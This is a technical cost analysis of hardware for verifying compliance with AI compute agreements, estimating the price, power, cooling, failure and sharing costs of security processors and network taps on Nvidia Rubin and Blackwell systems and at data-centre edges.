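A sole supplier of a compulsory device could still charge a high price. At Astera's margin, the custom device would sell for $6,800 per port, or $13,600 for Rubin's two ports. That is 9% of Rubin's all-in cost, above the 5% that Petrie and Aarne would accept under regulation. A margin that high is less likely on a complete card than on a chip. Market Inference attributes a fall in Astera's margin, from 76.4% to 75.7%, to the larger share of hardware modules in its sales.

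The sponsor of an agreement could avoid monopoly prices by owning the design and inviting several manufacturers to bid. The open design that Petrie and Aarne want for auditing would make this easier. The savings would have to cover the cost of observers at each additional factory.

### Replacing or reprogramming a card

The marginal cost can be far lower if the security processor takes over the job of a card that the server needs anyway. The buyer then pays only the difference between the two cards:

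> marginal cost = price of the new card + its share of engineering − price of the card it replaces

Besides inspecting traffic, a replacement for the ConnectX-9 would need RDMA, congestion control and load balancing that perform as well as Nvidia's. In some servers it would also need a PCIe switch. Nvidia describes the ConnectX-8 as the first card of its kind with a built-in PCIe 6 switch.

If these functions enlarged the chip from 25 to 100 mm², its price would rise by about $75, bringing the card's selling price to $2,460 before engineering costs. The larger expense is the design work, assumed here to be $300 million, three times the budget for the separate device. The table uses the ConnectX-8's price of $2,080 for the card being replaced because the ConnectX-9 has no public price.

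Two other options keep Nvidia's card. One adds a guarantee processor to the next ConnectX chip, which already has the lanes and encryption. The extra 5 mm² or so of silicon would cost about $2 to make and sell for about $7 at Nvidia's margin. Engineering would cost about $29 million, based on the high end of Petrie and Aarne's labour estimate for the processor and the earlier budgets for firmware, testing and certification. The other changes only the firmware of existing cards and would cost about $17 million.

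| Option | Cost per port, 1 million ports | Cost per port, 100,000 ports | Cost per Rubin accelerator, 1 million ports | Share of all-in cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Add a separate custom device | $2,460 | $3,360 | $4,920 | 3.3% |
| Replace the card, no credit for the old one | $2,760 | $5,460 | $5,530 | 3.7% |
| Replace the card, full credit for the old one | $680 | $3,380 | $1,370 | 0.9% |
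| Build the processor into the next ConnectX | $36 | $290 | $70 | Under 0.1% |
| Change the firmware of existing cards | $17 | $170 | $33 | Under 0.1% |

At a million ports, replacing the card saves almost three-quarters of the cost of adding a device, but only if the buyer gets the full credit. At 100,000 ports, the extra engineering cancels the saving. The $2,080 credit also does little for an FPGA card, reducing its cost from $14,300 to about $12,200 per port.

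Whether buyers would get the credit depends on Nvidia and on timing. An operator replacing a card in a server it already owns gets back only the old card's resale value. For a new rack, Nvidia would have to sell the system without its own network cards and reduce the price accordingly. Some customers already substitute another module for BlueField-4, so such a sale is conceivable. But Chu and colleagues report that Nvidia is taking more control over the rack's design and leaving the largest operators less room to customise it.

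The cheapest options in the table require the most trust in Nvidia. Changing the firmware costs almost nothing per accelerator, but the changed code runs on a chip that auditors can't inspect. Building in a guarantee processor with an open design would require less trust, but auditors would still have to trust the closed circuits that pass data to it.

### The case for the network card

Petrie and Aarne favour starting with the network card partly because servers already have one, which keeps costs low, and partly because all communication between accelerators over the data-centre network passes through it. An operator who bypasses the card loses that connection. The card can also use direct memory access to read the accelerator's memory and compare what it finds with the operator's declarations. It is usually simpler than a CPU, so attackers have fewer places to look for flaws. Designers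 can add it later in an accelerator's development than they can change the accelerator chip, and they can reuse its circuits and software elsewhere.

The proposal is to first look for ways to reprogram existing cards, especially ConnectX and Nitro, with help from their designers. Future cards would include the guarantee processor and a buffer that lets it read a small fraction of the passing data.

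All of this requires help from the companies involved. Secure boot prevents a third party from changing the firmware on a ConnectX card without Nvidia's cooperation. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, Nvidia's confidential-computing mode blocked other companies' devices from reading accelerator memory directly, and Nvidia might have had to change that too.

Operators would have to do even more. They would need to test the new card with their own software, change how they form clusters and manage encryption keys, and accept that a fault in the card could interrupt a training run. Petrie and Aarne say deployment would take "substantial cooperation" from accelerator designers or data-centre operators, with more needed for a network card than for a management module. If little cooperation is likely, they suggest working on less disruptive devices and accepting weaker security.

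For this reason, Cankaya prefers to add a separate tap in the near term. Replacing network hardware could help a verifier confirm that different types of traffic stay on separate links, but adding a tap disrupts the operator less. The disagreement arises partly because Cankaya mainly wants to collect evidence, while Petrie and Aarne also want to enforce rules.

Rubin's design favours Cankaya's approach for an outside supplier. Chu and colleagues describe a network module that holds two ConnectX-9 chips, two optical connectors and a slot for a drive, and plugs into the tray through one special connector. A replacement would have to match the whole module, whereas a separate device could connect to the network cables at the front. Nvidia, or an operator with Nvidia's help, could change the module much more easily.

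Even a perfect network card would miss some traffic. Cankaya points out that Google can connect more than 9,000 TPUs in one pod without using the network between pods, so an entire frontier training run could finish without passing through a tap on that network. For those systems, a verifier would need to monitor the links inside the pod or rely on what enters and leaves the data centre and its storage.

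## Board space, power, cooling and failures

Powering the two custom network devices that each Rubin accelerator needs for security adds about $340 over three years. Failures could cost several times as much, because one failed device can interrupt a training job that runs on 100,000 accelerators.

Amounts without a named source are this report's estimates. They are based on a cost of $5.71 an hour for a Rubin accelerator, which is its all-in cost of $150,000 spread over three years.

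### The size of each device

A chip's package is often much larger than the die inside it, because every wire needs a contact on the underside. AMD's VP1102 FPGA has 2,785 contacts, as its part number indicates. At an assumed spacing of 0.92 mm, those contacts need a package about 50 mm square. The custom chips for the host and network links need a few hundred contacts each, so a package 20 mm square should be enough for each chip.

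The network device's card should be about the size of a ConnectX-8 card, which carries the same traffic. NVIDIA sells the ConnectX-8 on a standard 69 × 168 mm card and on a 115 × 76 mm card for cloud servers. An FPGA device needs more room for power regulators and converter chips, so the table assumes a taller card.

| Case | Version | Chip package | Card | Where it could go |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
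| Host link | Custom | 20 × 20 mm | 69 × 168 mm | Between a PCIe accelerator and its slot |
| Host link | FPGA | 50 × 50 mm | 111 × 168 mm | The same, in a roomier server |
| Network link | Custom | 20 × 20 mm | 69 × 168 mm | A free card slot, or a box outside the tray |
| Network link | FPGA | 50 × 50 mm | 111 × 168 mm | The same, with an extra power cable |
| Scale-up | Custom | 40 × 40 mm | None | On a redesigned accelerator board |
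| Scale-up | FPGA | Five of 50 × 50 mm or more | None | Nowhere practical |

### Free room in current servers

Nvidia's Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72, has 18 compute trays, each 1U (44 mm) tall. According to SemiAnalysis, each tray holds two boards, each with one CPU and two GPUs. NVIDIA's *Hardware* lists four ConnectX-7 network cards per tray, or two per board. The tray also holds two BlueField-3 cards, four data drives and a boot drive.

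Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a guarantee processor into an open PCIe slot, and note that operators may not use all eight drive slots in these trays. Lenovo's tray for the newer Blackwell Ultra also holds up to eight drives. But each slot has four PCIe 5.0 lanes, which together carry 16 gigabytes per second each way, an eighth of the speed in the host-link case. A drive slot is also the end of a link, so traffic between the accelerator and its CPU doesn't pass through it. A small device there could read samples of the accelerator's memory or keep logs, but it couldn't block anything.

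Full-size card slots are more useful. Supermicro offers its GB200 tray with eight drive bays and two full-length slots, or with four of each. HPE puts a BlueField-3 in the first of two slots and leaves the second for an optional network card. An in-line network device could use a free slot just for power and cooling, with one cable running from the accelerator's network port to the device and another from the device to the switch. A full-length card measures about 111 × 312 mm and has room for two custom devices, so two free slots could cover all four cluster ports in a tray.

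A Rubin tray has less room. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists four bays for data drives, one for a start-up drive, and eight 800-gigabit ports. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia lets customers replace only the BlueField-4, power delivery and management modules, and the replacements must match the originals' size and connectors. The most suitable space for a third-party device is therefore the BlueField-4's, which most large operators want for their own network cards.

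Rubin's drive bays are twice as fast but further from the accelerator. The drives connect to the accelerator through the ConnectX-9 and then the Vera CPU. A device in a drive bay would have to rely on all of these parts to report the accelerator's memory accurately.

Boxes outside the tray avoid Nvidia's size limits but need a lot of rack space. The rack has 144 cluster ports, and an in-line device needs two connectors for each, or 288 in total. If 32 connectors fit across the front of a 1U box, the boxes take up 9U. Rubin's trays and power shelves already fill 39U, and two management switches would bring that to 41U. In a 48U rack, the height HPE gives for its GB200 system, that leaves 7U. Some of the devices would have to go in a neighbouring rack, where the longer cables might need their own optics. Those optics would add about $1,400 per device to the parts cost, the difference between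 the middle and high allowances for connectors and optics.

A device on the host link could fit between a PCIe accelerator card and its slot if the server has enough height or depth. Nvidia's eight-accelerator servers mount the accelerators on a shared board instead, so the device would have to go into the connections between that board and the CPUs.

### Why the scale-up links need a new board

NVLink signals leave the back of the Rubin board through connectors that plug into the rack's copper backplane. An in-line chip would have to go between each accelerator and those connectors, so Nvidia would have to move other parts and reroute the wires.

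Rubin's signaling makes a security processor harder to add. Chu and colleagues explain that data travels in both directions at once over the same pair of wires. Each receiver subtracts a copy of its own outgoing signal to recover the incoming one, and a slight timing error can break the link. The security processor would have to do this subtraction on both sides. It couldn't use separate wires for each direction instead, because that would double the backplane's roughly 5,000 cables, which already caused reliability problems on Blackwell.

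The board also has little spare power. It receives about 4,800 watts for two accelerators and a CPU. When both accelerators run at their maximum of 2,300 watts each, only about 200 watts are left for the CPU. Two scale-up security processors would need about 400 watts.

The redesign itself would cost Nvidia little per accelerator. If it cost $20 million and Nvidia spread that over a million accelerators, it would add $20 to each.

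### How much power the devices draw

Searches found no power measurements for either type of security processor. The custom-chip estimates assume that a fast lane uses five trillionths of a joule to send and receive each bit. At that rate, eight 200-gigabit lanes draw 8 watts, and the host link's 32 lanes draw about 10. With either set of lanes, encryption, memory and small processors add perhaps 8 watts and the power regulators waste some more, which brings the total to about 20 watts. The scale-up chip's 144 lanes draw 144 watts, and the complete device draws about 200.

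The FPGA versions for the host and network links draw about 120 watts, including 100 for the FPGA. A scale-up device with five FPGAs would draw at least 500 watts, and more if it encrypted all the traffic.

Optical transceivers can use as much power as the chip. Chu and colleagues put the power use of an 800-gigabit transceiver at 16 to 17 watts. If a custom network device needs two more transceivers because it is in another rack, its power use rises from 20 watts to more than 50.

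### Electricity, capacity and displaced accelerators

Electricity is the smallest part of the power bill:

> yearly electricity cost = watts × overhead for cooling and power losses × 8,760 hours ÷ 1,000 × price per kilowatt-hour

A 50-watt device with an overhead factor of 1.2 uses 526 kilowatt-hours a year, which costs $42 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.14 and price of 8.34 cents also give $42. Both figures assume full power because a security processor's lanes stay on even when the accelerator is idle, although Epoch AI assumes that the whole data centre uses 71% of its capacity on average.

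The data centre also needs enough electrical equipment, cooling and floor space to support those 50 watts. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) gives average construction costs of $14 to $16 per watt for the most demanding sites. Turner & Townsend (2025) report $14.20 to $15.20 per watt in Zurich, Singapore and Tokyo, the most expensive cities in their index. CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* cites a wider range across North America, from $8.90 to $23.30 per watt, excluding the AI chips.

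At $15 per watt, capacity for a 50-watt device costs $750. The building will outlast the accelerator, so only part of that cost should be charged to one device. Epoch AI converts construction costs to yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.13, which covers wear and the cost of capital. This gives $98 a year, more than twice the cost of the electricity. An estimate based on rents is similar. CBRE expects customers who need 250 to 500 kilowatts to pay more than $215 per kilowatt a month, which is more than $129 a year for 50 watts.

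The cost is highest where an operator can't get more power, because every watt for a security processor is then one less for accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that a typical AI data centre costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year, including servers, buildings and running costs. If the computing is worth what the data centre costs, 50 watts are worth $425 a year, about ten times the electricity cost and four times the capacity cost.

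The result is similar for Rubin. Chu and colleagues estimate a capital cost of $3.28 per accelerator-hour for a large cloud company, and put the rack's maximum power at 220 kilowatts, or 3,056 watts per accelerator. At those figures, 50 watts of accelerator capacity is worth $470 a year.

The table uses Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million. That figure already includes electricity and buildings, so the last column is an alternative to the two before it.

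| Device | Power | Electricity, 3 years | Power capacity, 3 years | Displaced accelerators instead, 3 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Host- or network-link custom chip | 20 W | $50 | $120 | $510 |
| Host- or network-link FPGA | 120 W | $300 | $700 | $3,060 |
| Scale-up custom chip | 200 W | $500 | $1,170 | $5,100 |
| Scale-up, five FPGAs | 500 W or more | $1,260 or more | $2,930 or more | $12,750 or more |

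For Rubin's two network ports, custom devices add about $340 if the operator can build more capacity and $1,020 if it can't. FPGA devices add $2,000 and $6,100 in the same two cases. Chu and colleagues say that conventional eight-accelerator Rubin servers have only one 800-gigabit card per accelerator, which halves these amounts for those servers.

The displacement figures are probably too high for most sites. An operator planning a new site would buy fewer accelerators, so it would lose only the profit on them. An operator of an existing site could lower every accelerator's power limit slightly instead of switching some off. Chu and colleagues report that raising Rubin's limit from 1,800 to 2,300 watts increases the rack's power by 20% but its performance by much less. Taking 40 watts from an accelerator near its maximum power should therefore reduce its performance by a smaller percentage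 than its power.

The rack's own power supplies are unlikely to be the limit. Rubin's four shelves provide 110 kilowatts each, so three could still supply 330 kilowatts if one failed. The GB200 rack has less to spare. It keeps half of its eight 33-kilowatt shelves in reserve, which leaves 132 kilowatts for a load of about 120. An FPGA device for each of the 72 accelerators would use 8.6 of the remaining 12 kilowatts.

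### Cooling an extra chip

In a GB200 tray, liquid flows through cold plates on the CPUs and GPUs, while fans cool the network cards and drives. According to Chu and colleagues, liquid removes 85% of the heat and air removes 15%. The fans therefore remove about 250 watts per accelerator. A 20-watt custom device adds 8% to that, which the fans can probably handle. A 120-watt FPGA device adds almost 50%, so the server maker would have to check the airflow and might need stronger fans.

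Rubin trays have no fans. Each module has its own cold plate connected to pipes in the middle of the tray, and a single plate covers the whole accelerator board. An extra card would need a cold plate and a connection to those pipes. Adding any chip to the accelerator board would require a new plate, because the existing one fits the current layout.

A device that replaces an existing module could use that module's cooling connection. For example, a device in a drive bay could use the drive's cooling plate, as long as it was no thicker or hotter than a drive.

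The plate must also fit tightly. For a ConnectX-8 version cooled by the server maker's hardware, NVIDIA (2026) specifies four screws, even pressure, and a thermal pad that conducts at least 2.5 watts per metre per degree. With a 1 mm pad of that material, a 20 mm package giving off 20 watts would be about 20°C hotter than the plate. Chu and colleagues expect the coolant to leave the rack at up to 65°C, so the package would reach about 85°C. Many chips can run at that temperature, but a thicker pad or a poor fit could make the package too hot.

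We found no price for a small cold plate of this kind. If we assume each plate and its connections cost $100, cooling Rubin's two network devices adds $200.

A sealed enclosure makes cooling more expensive because all of the accelerator's heat has to cross the seal. Petrie and Aarne describe putting a very thin barrier between the chip and its cold plate, or running the coolant pipes through the enclosure wall. The option that looks safest is a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure, which passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall. For air-cooled hardware, they suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool or a camera.

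A heat exchanger works only if the water outside is cooler than the liquid inside. Rubin accepts coolant at 45°C, so if the exchanger needs a 5°C difference, the building must supply water at 40°C. An operator in a hot climate might need to install chillers to do that. Chu and colleagues estimate that chillers cost $0.5 million per megawatt and simpler outdoor coolers cost $0.2 million. The difference is about $920 per Rubin accelerator. Most operators of Blackwell racks still design for water at 20°C to 30°C, so they may already have the chillers.

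### How often a device would fail

An in-line device that enforces rules has to block traffic when it fails, because otherwise an operator could get around it by cutting its power. Its accelerator then loses the link until someone replaces the device. If an agreement only requires evidence, a bypass could reconnect the link and record an alarm. Cankaya notes that a passive optical tap affects the live link only by weakening the signal. Such a tap therefore doesn't need a bypass.

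No failure data exist for security processors, but data on network hardware are a reasonable substitute. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites production data from Alibaba in which 0.057% of links between network cards and switches failed each month, or about 0.7% a year.

Meta's recent data are similar. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a job on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server has eight GPUs, that is 0.105 interruptions per GPU a year. Network switches and cables caused 5.3% of the interruptions, or 0.006 per GPU a year. PCIe devices caused another 18%, but many of those devices were faulty GPUs or drives with a firmware bug.

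Network cards can cause more failures. *SHIFT* (2025) reports that they caused 9.1% of Alibaba's training failures. Applying that share to Meta's overall failure rate gives about 1% per GPU per year, which this report uses as the failure rate for a security processor.

The true rate could be several times higher, especially at first. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, which implies almost three times the failure rate per GPU of their smaller job. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on newly introduced accelerators, which kept part of the cluster out of use. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM's AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many repairs required the vendor's help.

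*MCCL* (2026) cites a much worse, illustrative scenario in which each link lasts five years on average, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has its first failure within half an hour. At the rate Alibaba measured, 100,000 links would have a failure about every 13 hours.

FPGAs can also fail without any part wearing out. Radiation sometimes flips a bit in the memory that holds the configuration, which can change the circuit. Using fault injection and radiation tests, Keller and Wirthlin estimated that 100,000 FPGAs in Denver would have one configuration upset every half-hour, or one every 5.7 years per FPGA. They also estimated that silent data corruption would occur somewhere in the group every 0.5 to 11 days. A device can continuously check its configuration and repair such errors, but a security processor that silently corrupts training data or stops enforcing a rule may be worse than one that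 shuts down. A custom chip has no configuration memory, though its other memory still needs error correction.

### What a failure costs

The cost of the idle accelerator is small:

> expected loss per year = failures per year × hours to repair × hourly value of the accelerators that stop

If two devices each have a 1% chance of failing in a year and take a day to replace, the downtime costs 0.02 × 24 hours × $5.71 an hour, or about $3 per accelerator a year. If a technician has to remove the whole tray for a week, four accelerators stop and the cost rises to $77.

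In most large training jobs, however, all the accelerators must work at the same time. One failure stops every accelerator until the job restarts from its last saved copy, so the loss per accelerator grows with the size of the job:

> loss per accelerator per year = failures per device × devices per accelerator × accelerators in the job × length of each stop × hourly value

Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart at about 100,000 GPUs takes up to 10 minutes. At the failure rate they expect, training would make progress only 44% of the time. They instead divide the job into groups that each train a copy of the model on different data. When a GPU fails, only its group goes offline, which cuts the stop to three minutes and raises productive time to 80%.

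| What stops after each failure | Loss per accelerator per year |
|---|---:|
| One accelerator, for a day | $3 |
| A tray of four, for a week | $77 |
| A job on 10,000 accelerators, for 5 minutes | $95 |
| A job on 100,000 accelerators, for 3 minutes | $570 |
| A job on 100,000 accelerators, for 10 minutes | $1,900 |

Over three years, the three-minute case costs about $1,700 per accelerator, five times as much as the power for two custom devices. The amounts in the table exclude work lost since the last saved copy, and they all triple if the devices fail three times as often. More of the engineering budget should therefore go to improving reliability than to making small savings on parts. A careless rule could also cost as much as a bad component, because false alarms that block legitimate traffic have the same effect as failures.

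A device that slows down can be harder to find than one that stops working. *MCCL* explains that such faults persist over thousands of training steps, and in synchronous training the other accelerators have to wait for the slowest one. The operator would need performance readings from the security processor to tell whether it was causing the delay.

Replacing failed devices adds a little more to the cost. If 1% of devices fail each year, replacements over three years cost about $150 per Rubin accelerator for custom devices and about $860 for FPGA devices. Operators also keep spare accelerators ready. Salpekar and colleagues say this avoids a wait of up to five minutes while the system finds a replacement.

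Full redundancy is harder to justify. A second custom device on each port would cost another $4,920 per accelerator, plus power, but would avoid about $1,700 of interruptions in the three-minute case. Putting two ports on the same device would be cheaper but wouldn't protect against a failure of the device. *SHIFT* describes the same weakness in network cards that combine two ports.

Backup is cheaper on Rubin because it already has two network cards per accelerator. If each card has its own security processor, the accelerator could continue at half its network speed after one fails. The training software would have to move the traffic to the other card without restarting the job.

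### Repairs inside a sealed enclosure

Sealing the hardware also makes ordinary accelerator failures more expensive. In Meta's job, GPU memory and GPU computing faults caused 30% of interruptions, a rate of about 3.2 faults per 100 GPUs a year. If every such fault needed a repair and nobody could open the enclosure, a sealed rack of 72 accelerators would lose about seven of them in three years. An average of 5% of the rack would be out of use over that period, costing about $7,200 per accelerator. That estimate is probably too high, because some faults clear after a restart, but it is more than the price of two custom security processors.

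Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep working after a few fail. They think this is easier in an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, than in Google's TPU grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Smaller enclosures would let an operator replace one accelerator at a time, but each enclosure would need its own seal, sensors and cooling connections.

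An enclosure that destroys its contents after a break-in could also destroy them after a false alarm. If one in 1,000 enclosures did so each year, the expected loss would be $55 a year for each $55,000 accelerator.

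## Sharing one processor among several accelerators

Two custom network devices cost about $4,920 for each Rubin accelerator. Devices at the edge of a data centre, where traffic enters and leaves, could need only $4.40 of parts per accelerator, mainly because very little of an accelerator's traffic leaves the building. A few devices can handle a whole site, but traffic that stays inside doesn't pass through them.

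Amounts without a named source are own estimates.

### From the accelerator to the edge

A shared device has to carry the combined traffic of every accelerator behind it, so one large device for all eight cluster-network ports of a Rubin tray would save little over eight small ones. The saving comes from moving to a link that carries less traffic, such as the single 800-gigabit port that connects the tray's four accelerators to storage and the outside world. NVIDIA places its BlueField-4 on this front-end network, under the name "Scale-In".

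A device placed farther from the accelerator misses more of its traffic. A device on both of an accelerator's cluster-network ports misses only the traffic that stays on NVLink inside the rack. One on the tray's front-end port also misses the cluster network, which carries most of the data that accelerators exchange in training. One on the rack's front-end connection also misses front-end traffic between trays in that rack. A device shared by a group of racks also misses traffic between those racks, including files from any storage they share. A device at the edge of the data centre misses all traffic that stays within the site.

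The table shows the cost of each position for a programme covering one million Rubin accelerators. The costs are based on the 800-gigabit devices from earlier sections and include a 30% supplier margin and the full engineering budget. The last three rows also include optical transceivers for both sides of the device.

| Position | Accelerators per device | Speed available to each | FPGA version, per accelerator | Custom version, per accelerator |
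|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accelerator, both cluster ports | 0.5 | 1,600 Gb/s | $28,600 | $4,810 |
| Tray, front-end port | 4 | 200 Gb/s | $3,610 | $690 |
| Rack | 72 | 11 Gb/s | $260 | $160 |
| Four racks | 288 | 2.8 Gb/s | $86 | $115 |
| Data-centre edge | 2,667 | 0.3 Gb/s | $36 | $102 |

The rack row assumes 18 trays share one 800-gigabit connection. Loading a one-terabyte model into the rack would then take ten seconds instead of about half a second, a delay that most operators could probably accept.

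Sharing doesn't reduce the engineering cost per accelerator, because the design cost is still spread over the same million accelerators. A custom chip therefore loses its advantage as each device is shared more widely. One device for every four racks comes to about 3,500 devices, well short of the roughly 8,400 at which a custom network chip breaks even.

A tray or rack device could partly make up for not covering the cluster network if the agreement also limited that network's speed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested such a limit on two servers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. Training averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers. Generating text, images and video stayed below 1 megabyte per second, except while the model was loading. A low-communication training method cut the total data sent from over 10 terabytes to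 about 100 gigabytes, but sending that much at 1 megabyte per second would still take 28 hours. Enforcing a limit only requires counting bytes, and they report that Amodo Design has prototyped one at tray level with DPUs. The main risk is that better low-communication methods could make training practical under the limit.

### The edge estimate

Cankaya's research note on network taps is the most detailed costing of shared devices. It prices taps at the data-centre edge, on the storage network and on the links between groups of accelerators. The figures cover only parts, not the physical security needed to stop an operator from running a cable around the tap.

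The note's basic unit is a Supermicro system of 32 servers and 256 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. Its traffic estimate starts from speeds published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, whose servers each generate about 14,800 tokens (word fragments) per second. With 26 servers generating answers and six processing prompts, the unit produces 385,000 tokens per second. Chatbots stream each token in its own text wrapper, and the two together take up about 250 bytes, so the answers total 96 megabytes, or 0.77 gigabits, per second. The prompts add less than 2 megabytes per second.

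A site with 200,000 GPUs has just under 800 of these units and sends out about 600 gigabits per second. Cankaya multiplies this by 100 to allow for other traffic, which gives 60 terabits per second. At 400 gigabits each, that takes 150 FPGAs, with two transceivers apiece because they forward the traffic as well as reading it:

> 150 × $5,000 + 300 × $450 = $885,000

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1, which uses the same Supermicro system, cost about $9.3 billion. At $4.40 per GPU, the parts come to 0.01% of that.

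A finished product would cost more, because the sum excludes circuit boards, assembly and the supplier's margin. Seventy-five complete 800-gigabit FPGA devices with optics would sell for about $1.2 million, or $6.10 per GPU. The FPGA sizing also covers only header reading and hashing, but Cankaya wants edge devices to delay packets as well, so that an operator can't hide messages in the packets' timing. Holding 10 milliseconds of traffic in one direction at 400 gigabits per second takes 500 megabytes of memory, far more than fits on the FPGA.

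The cost of engineering matters more than either. The $29.6 million engineering budget for an FPGA product adds $148 per GPU if only one site of this size ever uses it.

A failed edge device cuts off many accelerators at once. Cankaya puts the revenue of one 256-GPU unit at $100,000 a day, based on 50 billion output tokens at $2 per million. At the note's speed of 385,000 tokens per second, however, the unit would produce only 33 billion tokens a day, worth $66,500. At the lower figure, if a device serving one unit has a 1% chance of failing each year and takes a day to replace, the expected loss is $2.60 per GPU a year. With a hundredfold margin at the edge, the remaining devices could take over the failed device's traffic.

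### If the traffic estimate is wrong

The cost estimate depends on traffic staying within a hundred times what users' requests generate, according to *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation. This hundredfold margin is a guess, and the paper lists the real mix of traffic at the edge as an open question.

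Faster accelerators reduce the margin. The note's figures imply about 1,500 output tokens per second per GPU. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give at most 10,000 for a large DeepSeek model on existing hardware. At that upper figure, the site would send 4 terabits per second and the margin would fall from 100 to 15.

The next table keeps the note's prices and changes only the traffic.

| Traffic leaving 200,000 GPUs | FPGAs | Parts | Per GPU | Share of a $9.3 billion site |
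|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 Tb/s (users' requests only) | 2 | $11,800 | $0.06 | 0.0001% |
| 4 Tb/s (faster GPUs) | 10 | $59,000 | $0.30 | 0.0006% |
| 60 Tb/s (the note's assumption) | 150 | $885,000 | $4.40 | 0.01% |
| 600 Tb/s | 1,500 | $8.9 million | $44 | 0.1% |
| 6,000 Tb/s | 15,000 | $88.5 million | $443 | 1% |

The parts would reach 1% of the site's cost only if traffic were 10,000 times the basic estimate. The note's conclusion that edge devices are cheap could therefore hold even if its traffic estimate is badly wrong.

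Training one model across several data centres is the hardest case. When a reader raised it in the comments on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the paper's forum version, Cankaya replied that capturing all the traffic between the centres would be expensive and suggested sampling the links at random.

Storing data for later checks might cost more than the devices themselves. Training copies of a model have to exchange gradients, the corrections computed at each step. Sarbakysh and Moskvin put these at 1.34 terabytes for a model with 671 billion parameters and assume a step every ten seconds. If each site adds up its own gradients and sends only the total, the link carries 1.1 terabits per second each way, well inside the margin. But storing the data from just one direction would take 11.6 petabytes a day, or about €207,000 worth of hard drives daily at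 the drive price Cankaya and colleagues use.

### Sampling the links between groups

Inside the data centre there is far more traffic. Cankaya calculates that the links from one 256-GPU unit to the others can carry 204.8 terabits per second, so the note proposes copying the traffic on every link but recording only a small random sample. A splitter on each of 256 fibres diverts 5% or 10% of the light. An optical switch, which redirects light without converting it to electricity, connects one randomly chosen fibre at a time to an FPGA. The FPGA records about 20 gigabits per second, or 0.01% of the links' total capacity.

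The switch costs an estimated $10,000 to $15,000 and the FPGA $5,000. Amplifiers and splices bring the upper estimate to about $25,000 per unit. That is $98 per GPU, or 0.2% of the unit's $12 million price.

By the detection formula used earlier for falsified calculations, a 0.01% sample has a 99% chance of catching at least one block if an operator sends 46,000 undeclared blocks of training data. If each of the 256 fibres carries one block per training step, sending that many takes 180 steps, or half an hour at ten seconds per step. This assumes that the operator doesn't know which fibre will be sampled next and that even a fragment of a block can be recognised as undeclared.

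The $98 per GPU applies only where the links already use single-mode fibre, the type suited to longer distances. Shorter links often use multimode fibre, whose signal is too weak to split comfortably. Replacing the optics on 256 links at the note's price of $585 each would cost about $150,000 and raise the total to $683 per GPU. This accounts for the top of the range Cankaya gives for the different levels of the network, 0.2% to 1.5%. Splitting the signal is harder still in Google's TPU pods, because light travels both ways along the same fibre.

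Splitting the light also makes the links less reliable. Cankaya cites Meta's measurements of its own optical links, many of which have little signal to spare, and concludes that even half a decibel of extra loss would measurably raise failures across a fleet. Suppose the splitters raise Alibaba's link failure rate of 0.7% a year by a tenth. In a job on 100,000 Rubin accelerators where each interruption lasts three minutes, the extra interruptions would cost $60 per accelerator over three years, more than half the price of the tap.

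Supply could be a bigger obstacle than price. The note starts from a world stock of AI chips equal to about 15 million H100s, or 58,600 units, each needing one optical switch. Manufacturers made about 10,000 such switches in 2023, and one forecast puts 2029 output at just over 50,000. The note lists total demand as 390,600 switches, but that figure corresponds to the 100 million H100 equivalents projected by 2027 and is more than six times what the current stock needs. Cankaya recommends starting with edge taps, adding storage taps within about a year, and leaving the rest for later.

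### Two figures for the storage network

Storage traffic shows which models an operator loads and which data it trains on. Cankaya proposes hashing all of this traffic while the operator keeps the data. The estimated cost is 0.3% to 0.5% of the data centre's cost in the note's main text, but 0.6% to 0.75% in its appendix.

| Parts for one 256-GPU unit | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three to six FPGAs | $15,000 | $30,000 |
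| Optical receivers | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total if the fibre is already suitable** | **$35,000** | **$60,000** |
| Share of $12 million | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| New single-mode optics | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| **Total with new optics** | **$75,000** | **$100,000** |
| Share of $12 million | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The lower range covers only the FPGAs and receivers. The higher range results only from adding the $40,000 of new optics and using the cheaper receivers in both cases, for a total of $75,000 to $90,000. The appendix gives that range for sites that don't need new optics, which looks like a mistake. The correct figures are $137 to $234 per GPU without new optics and $293 to $391 with them.

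Both ranges assume that storage links are mostly idle. The unit's 128 storage ports could carry 25.6 terabits per second, but DeepSeek's file system averages a small fraction of its peak, so the note provides for only 3 terabits per second. Handling that traffic at 400 gigabits per second per FPGA, the rate used at the edge, takes eight FPGAs instead of three to six and raises the range for the case without new optics to 0.5–0.6%.

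If the operator wanted to run every storage port at full speed at once, the unit would need 64 FPGAs, and the total cost would be about $350,000, or nearly $1,400 per GPU. The low estimate therefore depends on the operator agreeing to stagger its heaviest transfers. Cankaya considers staggering them a minor inconvenience, and the taps themselves could check that it happens.

### Why a tap's price is not an in-line processor's price

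Most of the note's taps only copy, hash or sample. Only the edge devices forward live traffic, and they handle very little of it. The note's percentages are therefore not the cost of putting a security processor on every accelerator.

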